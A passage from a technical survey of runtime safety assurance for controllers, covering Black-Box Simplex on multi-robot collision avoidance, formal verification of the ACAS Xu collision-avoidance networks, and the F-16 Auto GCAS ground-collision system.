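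Model-predictive control can guarantee that a plant obeys its constraints, provided the model is right (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). These two controllers give no such guarantee. They treat separation as one term among several in the objective, so the optimiser can give up some separation to make more progress, and their numerical solver may stop at a suboptimal plan. Sheikhi and colleagues deliberately degraded them by capping the number of iterations, so that the solver sometimes returned an unsafe plan.

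### The two-part test and a gap in it

The proposed plan has twelve commands for each robot. The first comes from the advanced controller and the next ten from the baseline controller, which starts from the state that the first command leads to. The last is zero acceleration, repeated forever. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it on two conditions:

- Every two robots stay at least 1.7 apart throughout the simulated trajectory.
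- In the final state, no two robots' headings cross. (The module draws a ray from each robot in the direction of its velocity.)

After the last command, the robots keep driving along those rays at constant speed, and the second condition is meant to rule out any later collision. Robots driving straight out from a common centre easily satisfy this condition, so the baseline controller's outward push tends to produce plans the module can accept. The robots start at rest, and the initial safe plan of zero acceleration keeps them there.

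The heading condition does not quite do its job, even when the model is exact. Suppose two robots approach each other in parallel lanes that are 1.0 apart. Their rays never cross, but the robots pass each other at a distance of 1.0. The condition also rejects harmless plans in which two paths cross but the robots reach the crossing at different times. An exact test is no harder to compute. If $r$ is one robot's position relative to the other and $w$ its relative velocity, the robots are already moving apart, or keeping their distance, when $r \cdot w \ge 0$. Otherwise their closest approach is

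$$\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 - \frac{(r\cdot w)^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}},$$

and the module can compare this distance with 1.7. Sheikhi and colleagues don't discuss the parallel-lane case. It is unlikely to arise while the baseline controller drives everyone outwards, but the safety theorem allows for a baseline controller that does anything at all.

### Seven robots, then twelve

In the first run, with seven robots, the baseline controller failed at step 11, returning a plan that ended with two robots on crossing paths. The decision module rejected that plan and carried out the stored one from the previous step, which moved all seven robots apart without a collision. Sheikhi and colleagues did not return control to the advanced controller afterwards because they wanted to show the stored plan working on its own.

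A stress test then used twelve robots and allowed reverse switching. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724. The margin of 0.024 is small, as one would expect from a layer that intervenes only when a plan fails the test. This was a single run, however, and repeated runs with twelve robots, described below, went much worse.

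### Bounding the possible states with zonotopes

These runs assume that the module has exact data for every position and that the robots move exactly as the model predicts. Sheikhi and colleagues also measured how much computation a check takes without those assumptions. They took the seven-robot scene at step 10 and calculated reachable sets instead of a single trajectory.

They stored the sets as zonotopes, a family of symmetric shapes that computers can process quickly. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, define a zonotope by a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_h$, called generators:

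$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \beta_i g_i \;\Big|\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \Big\}.$$

Each generator represents one independent source of error, with a direction and a maximum size. In the plane, two generators form a parallelogram, and each additional one in a new direction adds two sides.

A linear plant model moves a zonotope forward by multiplying the centre and every generator by the same matrix, so the number of generators doesn't change. A disturbance adds its own generators. The program finds how far the set extends from its centre along one coordinate by adding the absolute values of the generators' entries for that coordinate.

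The first test assumed sensor errors of up to 0.1, in any direction, in both the position and the velocity of each robot. A circle is not a zonotope, so Sheikhi and colleagues enclosed each error circle in a 16-sided polygon, which takes eight generators. Each robot therefore needs 16 generators, and all seven need 112 throughout the plan. The sets still grow, because a robot that is slightly faster than measured gets further ahead of its predicted position at every step. After twelve steps the position error can reach $0.1 + 12 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. Two robots could then be 0.92 closer together than predicted, so a plan would need a predicted separation of about 2.6 at its end to be sure of passing. Even at the start it would need 1.9, which is more than the 1.724 of the stress test.

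In the second test the sensors were almost exact, but a disturbance could shift each component of each robot's position and velocity by up to 0.02 at every step. Seven robots have 28 such components, so each step adds 28 generators. Including the 28 for the initial error, there are 364 generators after twelve steps.

On a laptop, a Python program bounded the reachable sets in about 1.5 milliseconds for the sensor error and about 2 milliseconds for the disturbances, both less than one per cent of the 300-millisecond time step. The composed system has 28 state variables, far too many for a grid, but its linear model suits zonotopes very well.

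Krsmanović and colleagues explain that, for longer plans and nonlinear plants, a program has to repeatedly replace the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators, for example by drawing a box around some of them. The larger set still contains every reachable state, so the check stays sound, but each replacement adds states that the plant cannot reach. If the plant's dynamics then rotate the box and the program draws a new box around it, the excess grows with each step. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and Jäger and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid reachability computations at runtime. A twelve-step plan with linear dynamics is short enough to avoid this effect.

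### What lasting disturbances do to a stored plan

Sheikhi and colleagues report only computing times for these two cases. The controllers ignored the uncertainty when planning, and the paper describes no complete crossing under disturbances. Its argument for the heading condition covers only robots that follow the model exactly.

This matters because the reachable sets cover only twelve steps, and the heading condition has to guarantee safety from then on. Sheikhi and colleagues do not calculate how far the robots could drift in that time, but it follows from their model. With disturbances of up to $\delta = 0.02$, the velocity error after $n$ steps can reach $n\delta$, and the position error along each axis can reach

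$$e_n = n\delta + 0.3\,\delta\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the sum of the direct shifts in position. The second is larger in the long run, because a shift in velocity moves the robot at every later step. The error is about 0.64 after twelve steps and about 32 after a hundred, which is more than the diameter of the circle.

Two robots that are 5 apart and driving directly away from each other at top speed have the safest possible headings. But if the disturbance steadily pushes them towards each other, both stop after 100 steps and turn round. At step 198, after 59 seconds, they are less than 1.7 apart. Even the initial plan fails, because the disturbance also moves robots at rest. The heading condition therefore cannot establish permanent safety under lasting disturbances. The theorem still holds, but a correct module would have to reject every plan that ends in zero acceleration.

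A disturbance may be unlikely to push in the worst direction for a whole minute. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that designers can describe model error by a probability distribution instead of a fixed bound. If the disturbances were independent and uniformly distributed between $-0.02$ and $0.02$, the position error after 100 steps would have a standard deviation of about 2 instead of a maximum of 32, but this is still more than the required separation. Some real disturbances, such as a sloping floor or a badly calibrated wheel, also push the same way at every step. In practice the drift stays small as long as the module keeps accepting new plans, because each one starts from a fresh measurement. The drift becomes dangerous when plan after plan fails and the robots follow an old one to its end, which is the situation the stored plan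 is meant to handle.

Sensor error alone is less serious because the velocity error stays constant and, for a robot at top speed, turns the true heading by at most three degrees. A stricter test that replaces each ray with a cone could allow for this deviation.

How fast errors grow depends on the plant. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives an error bound that levels off if the model shrinks the differences between states at every step, grows linearly if it preserves them, and may grow geometrically if it enlarges them. The paper's drone model enlarges them by up to five per cent per step, and the bound after 29 steps is about 62 times as large as after the first.

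### Ending a plan so that it stays safe

The simplest remedy is to end every plan with the robots stopped and their brakes on. This works if the disturbance cannot move a braked robot, which is a reasonable assumption for wheeled robots on a level floor. A hovering drone has no brakes, so it needs a controller that measures its drift and corrects it.

Such a feedback law changes the arithmetic completely. Let $e_p$ and $e_v$ be a robot's current deviations from its planned position and velocity, and add the correction

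$$a = -\tfrac{100}{9}\,e_p - \tfrac{20}{3}\,e_v$$

to the planned acceleration. In the robots' model, this law removes any deviation within two steps. Only the two latest disturbances then matter, and the position error along each axis never exceeds 0.046, however long the plan runs. The correction uses up to 0.64 of the available acceleration along each axis, so the planner has less to work with. The example also assumes exact measurements. A sensor error of 0.1 in position and velocity could by itself trigger a correction of about 1.8, more than the robots can deliver, and a designer would have to choose a gentler law that allows larger deviations.

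*Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) builds a stabilising feedback law into the plan so that the band of possible states around the planned path stays bounded. *Certified Neural Approximation* states that adding feedback does not guarantee a bounded error, so the bound has to be proved for the particular law used.

A more general remedy is to end the plan in a robust invariant set, which stays invariant under every permitted disturbance. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) ends its plans in such a set to prove that the plant obeys its constraints at all times. For the robots, the set could consist of separate parking places. Under the feedback law above, each robot would stay within 0.065 of its place, so places 1.83 apart would be enough. Allowing for disturbances usually makes an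 invariant set smaller, as *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) acknowledges. That paper compensates with a larger implicit safe set around the small one.

The feedback law and the robust set both require some of the offline proof that Black-Box Simplex was designed to avoid. But this proof is much smaller than in the original Simplex design, because the law only has to keep a single robot close to a planned path or a parking place. The law can be part of the low-level controller, which is already a trusted part of the architecture. The planner that steers the robots around each other can remain a black box.

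### Command blending

In the architecture described so far, a conflict between two robots sends the whole group back to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues reduce this cost with command blending, which lets some robots follow the new plan while others follow the old one:

1. The decision module checks the proposed plan for all the robots. If it passes, everyone follows it.
2. If two robots would collide, the module picks one of them and replaces its whole list of commands with its list from the stored plan.
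3. It checks the mixed plan for all the robots, because the old route of one robot may conflict with the new routes of others.
4. If the mixed plan fails, the module moves another robot back to its old route and checks again.

The procedure always ends because the module never picks the same robot twice. In the worst case, every robot returns to the stored plan, which is already known to be safe. Any mixture that takes effect has passed the full check, so the safety theorem still applies, and the order in which the module picks the robots affects only performance. A group of $n$ robots may need up to $n$ rounds, which takes more computation. If time runs out, the module uses the complete stored plan.

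In the designs that Jäger and colleagues review, "blending" means sending the plant a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. This average can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight at it. In command blending, each robot follows one plan or the other, so commands are never averaged. Command blending also differs from the design in *A distributed simplex architecture for multi-agent systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022), in which each robot has its own pair of controllers and switches between them independently. According to Sheikhi and colleagues, that design needs a control barrier function.

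### Safe robots that never arrive

Sheikhi and colleagues compared the two strategies on groups of 11 to 16 robots. Each run lasted 200 steps, or one minute of simulated time. A robot succeeded if it ended at or very close to its target.

| Robots | Success without blending (%) | Success with blending (%) | Mean final distance from target without blending | Mean final distance from target with blending |
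|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.67 | 100 | 19.77 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 8.33 | 99.17 | 22.86 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0 | 93.85 | 31.78 | 1.79 |
| 14 | 0 | 87.50 | 29.00 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 0 | 80.00 | 25.15 | 4.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 59.06 | 24.29 | 9.96 |

Every robot starts at a distance of 20 from its target. Without blending, robots in groups of 12 or more therefore ended up further from their targets, on average, than when they started.

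Without blending, probably either every robot in a run arrived or none did. The means and standard deviations for 11 and 12 robots each fit 12 runs, with every robot arriving in five of the runs with 11 robots and in one of the runs with 12, and none arriving in the others. Sheikhi and colleagues report 20 runs for each experiment, which does fit the result for 12 robots with blending. The comparison may therefore use fewer runs than they state, but the difference between the strategies is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

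The failures follow a pattern that Sheikhi and colleagues compare to a livelock, in which a system stays active but makes no progress. The advanced controller drives the robots towards the crowded centre until a plan fails the check. The baseline controller's stored plan then moves all of them outwards. Once they have spread out, the next proposal passes, the advanced controller takes over and the robots head for the centre again. Every step of this cycle complies with the safety rule, and the safety theorem doesn't rule out the cycle repeating forever. The transparency theorem doesn't rule it out either, because it applies only if the advanced controller's commands are always recoverable.

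Blending breaks the cycle in most cases because some robots keep moving towards their targets while others give way. It does not guarantee progress, and with 16 robots about two in five still failed to arrive within the minute. A decision module that tests only for collisions cannot distinguish a useful detour from a pointless one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this with a filter that checks, before a high-level command takes effect, whether the vehicle could still visit its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A similar test for the robots would have to reject a command that is safe but leads back into the same jam.

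## Verifying the ACAS Xu networks from the inside

White-box verification uses a controller's code, equations or network weights to prove properties of it before the machine runs, whereas runtime checks need no knowledge of how the controller works. Much of the research on white-box verification uses 45 small neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe them as one of the field's most popular benchmarks. A runtime layer could also guard an aircraft that follows these networks' advice, so white-box verification and runtime checks can be compared on the same controller.

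Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The others are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

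### How a network becomes a set of constraints

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number $a$, and outputs $\max(0, a)$. The unit is active if $a$ is positive and inactive otherwise. An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units in six layers, but two are enough to show how verification works. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let

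$$a_1 = x, \quad a_2 = x - 0.5, \quad h_1 = \max(0, a_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, a_2), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The output $y$ is zero up to $x = 0$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ always stays below 0.6. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input for which all these equations hold and $y \ge 0.6$. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input.

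Without the two $\max$ functions, this would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For each ReLU, the verifier must choose either $a \ge 0$ and $h = a$, or $a \le 0$ and $h = 0$. Once it has chosen for every unit, only linear constraints remain. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

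Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. The simplest bound treats each unit separately. Since $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is at least 0, $y$ is at most 1. This bound is too weak to prove the property because it ignores that $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $h_2$ is also large.

A better bound keeps the connection to $x$ by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU with a triangle around it. Then $h$ must be at least 0, at least $a$, and no higher than the straight line between the graph's two end points. For the first unit, that line is $(x+1)/2$. The largest value of $y$ under these linear constraints is still too high, at 0.75 when $x = 0.5$.

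The verifier now splits the problem on the first unit:

- If $x \le 0$, the first unit is inactive and $h_1 = 0$. Then $a_2$ is at most $-0.5$, so the second unit is inactive too, and $y = 0$.
- If $x \ge 0$, the first unit is active and $h_1 = x$. With $h_2$ at least 0 and at least $x - 0.5$, $y$ is at most 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which proves the property. One split was enough, although two units have four combinations, because the split also settled the second unit in the first case and the verifier didn't need to settle it in the second. Alternating between computing bounds and splitting cases is called branch and bound.

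Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, puts more emphasis on searching for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Suppose it has to find out whether $y$ can reach 0.4. It might start at $x = 0$, where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ are all zero. It raises $y$ to 0.4, which requires $h_1 = 0.4$. But $a_1$ is still zero, so the first unit's input and output no longer match. Reluplex repairs the mismatch by setting $a_1$, and therefore $x$, to 0.4. Now all the equations hold, so $y$ reaches 0.4 at $x = 0.4$, and the search needed no split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let the program split on a unit only after five attempts to repair it.

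### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues first tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

They then tested ten properties that describe sensible behaviour. The table shows seven of them:

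| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | both hold for all 42 | 8 and 3 |
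| 5. If the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11 |

The other three properties held for the one network on which each was tested, and each check took 6 to 50 hours. The listed times add up to about ten days. Splitting on roughly a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the remaining units, but property 1 alone took 1.5 million splits.

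Property 2 failed for 35 networks, yet Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers' requirement hadn't allowed for that. Verification only checks whether a network meets a requirement, so people still have to judge whether the requirement is right.

The proofs are also vulnerable to rounding error, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic instead of exact fractions, which would be much slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

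### The same properties in 2026

Developers of such tools have competed annually since 2020 in VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the thirteen tools solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The solved problems included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Part of the progress comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

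One of the three, α,β-CROWN, won the overall competition in 2026. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It uses linear bounds similar to the triangle above, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and combines them with branch and bound. PyRAT, another of the three, calculates with zonotopes, the symmetric sets from the robot experiments. For small networks it can split the input ranges instead of the units, which suits ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs.

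The best tools can therefore now solve the ACAS Xu problems easily, but those networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, and verifying networks in general is still hard. For a new set of problems, the organisers used six image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 per cent of 60,000 properties, and on 14 per cent of those for the hardest network. A network's structure can be an obstacle as well as its size. Another set contains networks, some derived from ACAS Xu, that a program has rewritten to compute the same function but leave the verifier with more undecided units. PyRAT solved only 78 per cent of that set.

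Anyone who relies on such a proof also relies on the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and more than 3,000 correct ones. Ladner and colleagues' long-term remedy is to require each tool to output a proof that can be checked independently. Independent checking matters more as AI systems begin to write the verifiers. Vibecheck, the third tool to solve every ACAS Xu problem, was written largely by Anthropic's Claude Code in two months. It came second overall and had no wrong answers.

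A tool can answer correctly without proving anything. SobolBox treats each network as a black box, samples many inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds. On ACAS Xu it gave 157 answers and received no penalty, but its author calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of image-generating networks, two of its answers were wrong.

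### Why a verified network can still cause a collision

All these properties concern a single run of a network. Property 3 guarantees a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It doesn't guarantee that the turn is large enough, or that the network won't advise the opposite turn a second later. To rule out collisions, a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the network receives new inputs, and so on until the encounter ends.

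Bak and Tran set out to prove this for the ACAS Xu prototype under favourable assumptions: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions. The system operates when the intruder is within 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres). A collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

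Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. A program rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. There are then only finitely many different inputs, and the program can find the advisory for each simply by running the network.
2. It covers all possible collisions with small sets of states. The first attempt needed 1,267,200 sets.
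3. For each set, it calculates which states lead into it one second later under a given advisory. The motion during that second is linear, so the result is exact.
4. It keeps only those states in which the network would actually have issued that advisory.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, one second further back each time. If no states remain, that set of collisions cannot occur. If the states go back beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

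The rounding itself could have caused such a collision, so Bak and Tran replay each encounter using the original network. They halve one of the rounding steps and try again if the aircraft do not collide in the replay.

The attempt to prove the whole system safe failed within a minute. The program found collisions in the rounded system, and they also occurred with the original network. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the two collided even though the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder was in range. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

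In a third encounter, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from $-180$ to $180$ degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They did prove that the rounded system never has a collision when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed again, and they found a collision using the original network at 964 feet per second.

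Random simulation was very unlikely to find that case. Developers had originally tested the networks with 1.5 million simulations. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in level flight and as many with changing vertical separation. The level encounters produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs, none with the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second. The encounters with changing vertical separation produced only 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, none above 343 feet per second. Such tests estimate how often collisions occur, but here they would have been misleading about which encounters are dangerous.

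The proof for fast aircraft has two limitations. It applies to the rounded system, so an engineer who wants to rely on it has to install the rounding step in front of the network. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran mention that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they didn't do this.

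According to Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof for a related system, Horizontal CAS, divided the states into 74 million parts, bounded the network's output for each, and worked forwards to find which parts the aircraft could reach. The method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, none of which Bak and Tran consider. But the Horizontal CAS networks had half as many units per layer as the ACAS Xu networks, both speeds were fixed, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, which is little more than two processor-hours even if all 128 processors were busy.

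### Proof in advance and checks at runtime

Black-Box Simplex could guard the same aircraft without any proof about the network. The two white-box methods and the runtime check compare as follows:

| | Verifying the network alone | Verifying the closed loop | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | the advisories obey a stated rule | no collision in any covered encounter | the aircraft stays in admissible states |
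| States covered | every input in a chosen range | every encounter in a chosen range | the states that the aircraft actually reaches |
| Model needed | only the network | network, aircraft and intruder | aircraft and intruder |
| After retraining | repeat every proof | repeat the whole analysis | no new proof |
| If the check fails | a counterexample or no answer | a counterexample or finer rounding | the stored plan takes over |
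| Main driver of cost | undecided units | number of state variables and fineness of rounding | length of the plan and number of vehicles |

Bak and Tran's analysis reveals before any flight that the network turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path in this encounter, but the network remains unsafe until someone repairs it. Black-Box Simplex would instead protect the aircraft during the encounter. Its decision module would already have a safe plan, since flying straight avoids the intruder. The module might let the aircraft begin the turn, but it would switch to a stored plan before a collision became unavoidable. However, the engineers might learn of the fault only from the override.

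The runtime check can start only if a safe plan exists when the intruder comes into range. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, there is enough time to find one. For example, if an aircraft flying head-on towards the intruder at 100 feet per second, the slowest speed they consider, turns at 3 degrees per second, it is about 560 feet to the side of the intruder's path after 15 seconds. The intruder, at its top speed of 1,200 feet per second, takes at least 46 seconds to arrive. After the turn, both aircraft fly straight, so the closest-approach formula from the robot experiments covers the rest of the encounter. The example also suggests that better turns could have avoided the collision between the slow aircraft and the fast intruder.

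Both methods are only as reliable as their assumptions about the intruder. If the intruder may turn, the set of positions it could occupy after 46 seconds becomes very large, and a runtime check would reject many plans. If the intruder is faster than the aircraft and deliberately steers towards it, there may be no safe plan, in which case neither a proof about the network nor a runtime check can help.

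Retraining a network invalidates every proof about its old weights, but networks as small as these can be verified again quickly. The competition's time limits allow at most six hours for all 186 properties, and Bak and Tran's restricted proof took half an hour. Having to repeat the proofs is therefore a weak argument for runtime checks here, though a common one. A failed verification creates more work, because engineers then have to find the cause and retrain again, and the next version may fail somewhere else. With Black-Box Simplex they can install the new network at once, although a worse network will trigger more overrides.

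The methods also scale differently. The computation needed to bound a network depends on its units, whereas Bak and Tran run the network without examining its weights, so their method works for any size or type of network. In that sense, they treat the network as a black box even though they prove their result in advance. They need to run it on millions of simulated states, so the method can't be used on a human pilot. The computation their method needs depends on the number of states. Halving all three rounding steps multiplies the number of starting sets by 32, because the sets cover two position coordinates, two speeds and one heading. A second intruder would add four more quantities. A runtime check follows only one plan at a time, so it stayed fast even for the seven robots, but it must repeat that work in every cycle while the machine runs.

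If a proof succeeds, engineers know before the first flight that the controller will not need to be overridden in the encounters the proof covers. No runtime check can provide that assurance. Black-Box Simplex guarantees safety but not progress, as the robots' traffic jam showed.

### Using proofs and runtime checks together

In verification-guided shielding, an offline verifier divides the controller's inputs into regions where it has proved the outputs safe and regions where it has not. The runtime check is active only in the unproved regions, which saves computing time. For the rounded ACAS Xu system, the check could be switched off whenever the aircraft flies faster than 1,000 feet per second. That would be wise only if the proof's assumptions also hold in flight. An intruder that turned would violate those assumptions, and the proof would no longer apply while the runtime check was off.

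Neural certificates move part of the closed-loop problem into a network that a verifier can examine. A certificate is a function, such as the barrier functions used in safety filters, that proves a controller safe if the function meets certain conditions everywhere. Finding one by hand is hard, so researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the conditions, so someone has to verify that it does.

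One set of problems in the 2026 competition does this by combining the plant's dynamics, the controller and the certificate into a single network, so that a standard tool can check whether the certificate is valid. Three tools solved all 12 problems, confirming six certificates and refuting six, but the plants had only two to six state variables. A similar set concerns the stability of a small drone with a neural controller. Only two tools proved any of its properties, and the proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the drone's dynamics, not to the exact equations.

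Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu move this verification to runtime in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). They argue that checking a certificate everywhere is wasteful because a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space. A grid over the whole space soon becomes too large to check, whereas a single path needs only about as many points as one side of that grid. The actual saving is smaller because the path isn't known in advance, so their monitor has to check a region around it. That region stays manageable if the monitor looks only a short time ahead.

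At each observation, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach within the lookahead time, and a verifier tests whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region. If the conditions don't hold, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe. The monitor can work without access to the controller, but it requires a reliable method for bounding the machine's future behavior.

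The lookahead time depends on how long the fail-safe takes. Suppose a vehicle needs $h = 2$ seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result must then remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next result arrives. The vehicle must still have 2 seconds to stop at that point, so the monitor has to look $h + 2\varepsilon = 2.2$ seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result is reliable if every check finishes within $\varepsilon$. They tested the monitor on a satellite rendezvous and report that it added little overhead.

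A warning doesn't always mean that the machine is in danger. The certificate may be wrong about a state in the region, but that state may be safe or the machine may never reach it. The monitor also doesn't check whether the fail-safe will work, so it still needs a trusted backup. Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, needs no certificate but holds a specific plan that it has already checked.

The Neural Simplex Architecture uses overrides to improve the controller. Its advanced controller is a neural network, and its baseline controller is verified, as in the original Simplex design. After an override, the system retrains the network while the machine is running and later returns control to the network. The developers tested this on a ground rover that had to reach a target among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

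Every update to such a network would invalidate a white-box proof about it. Neural Simplex doesn't need such a proof to be safe, because its verified baseline controller and decision module stay the same while the network changes. Black-Box Simplex would also allow this kind of retraining, without a verified baseline, because its safety theorem allows both controllers to change from one cycle to the next.

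## Auto GCAS: guarding a human pilot with a fixed recovery manoeuvre

Neither kind of advance proof from the previous section is possible for a human pilot, but a runtime layer can still protect the aircraft. F-16 fighters have carried such a layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot.

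The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to reduce controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). According to Weber, such accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says they usually happen because hard turns make the pilot faint or lose all sense of direction, or because a pilot who is overloaded or fixated on a target does not notice the ground.

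### One manoeuvre, checked against a map

On the F-16, the backup controller has a single manoeuvre. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which means that the lift is five times the aircraft's weight. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for the system imply a simple cycle:

1. A program predicts the path that the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now.
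2. It compares this path with the terrain in a stored elevation map, plus a safety buffer.
3. While the path clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps control. When the two meet, the system flies the manoeuvre.
4. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

This is an implicit safe set, tested by simulating the backup.

A simplified calculation shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. Let the aircraft fly at a constant speed $V$ on a path that points down at an angle $\gamma$. With the wings level and a lift of $n$ times the weight, the path turns upwards at the rate $g(n - \cos\gamma)/V$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. Adding up the descent until the path is level gives the height lost:

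$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

At 400 knots (675 feet per second) in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 1,000 feet of altitude during a 5 g pull. If the roll takes one second and the aircraft keeps diving meanwhile, it loses another 480 feet. On these assumptions, the system has to act at least 1,480 feet above flat ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g and over 400 knots above the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude" at about 11,000 feet and "pull up" at about 8,000. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled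 the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

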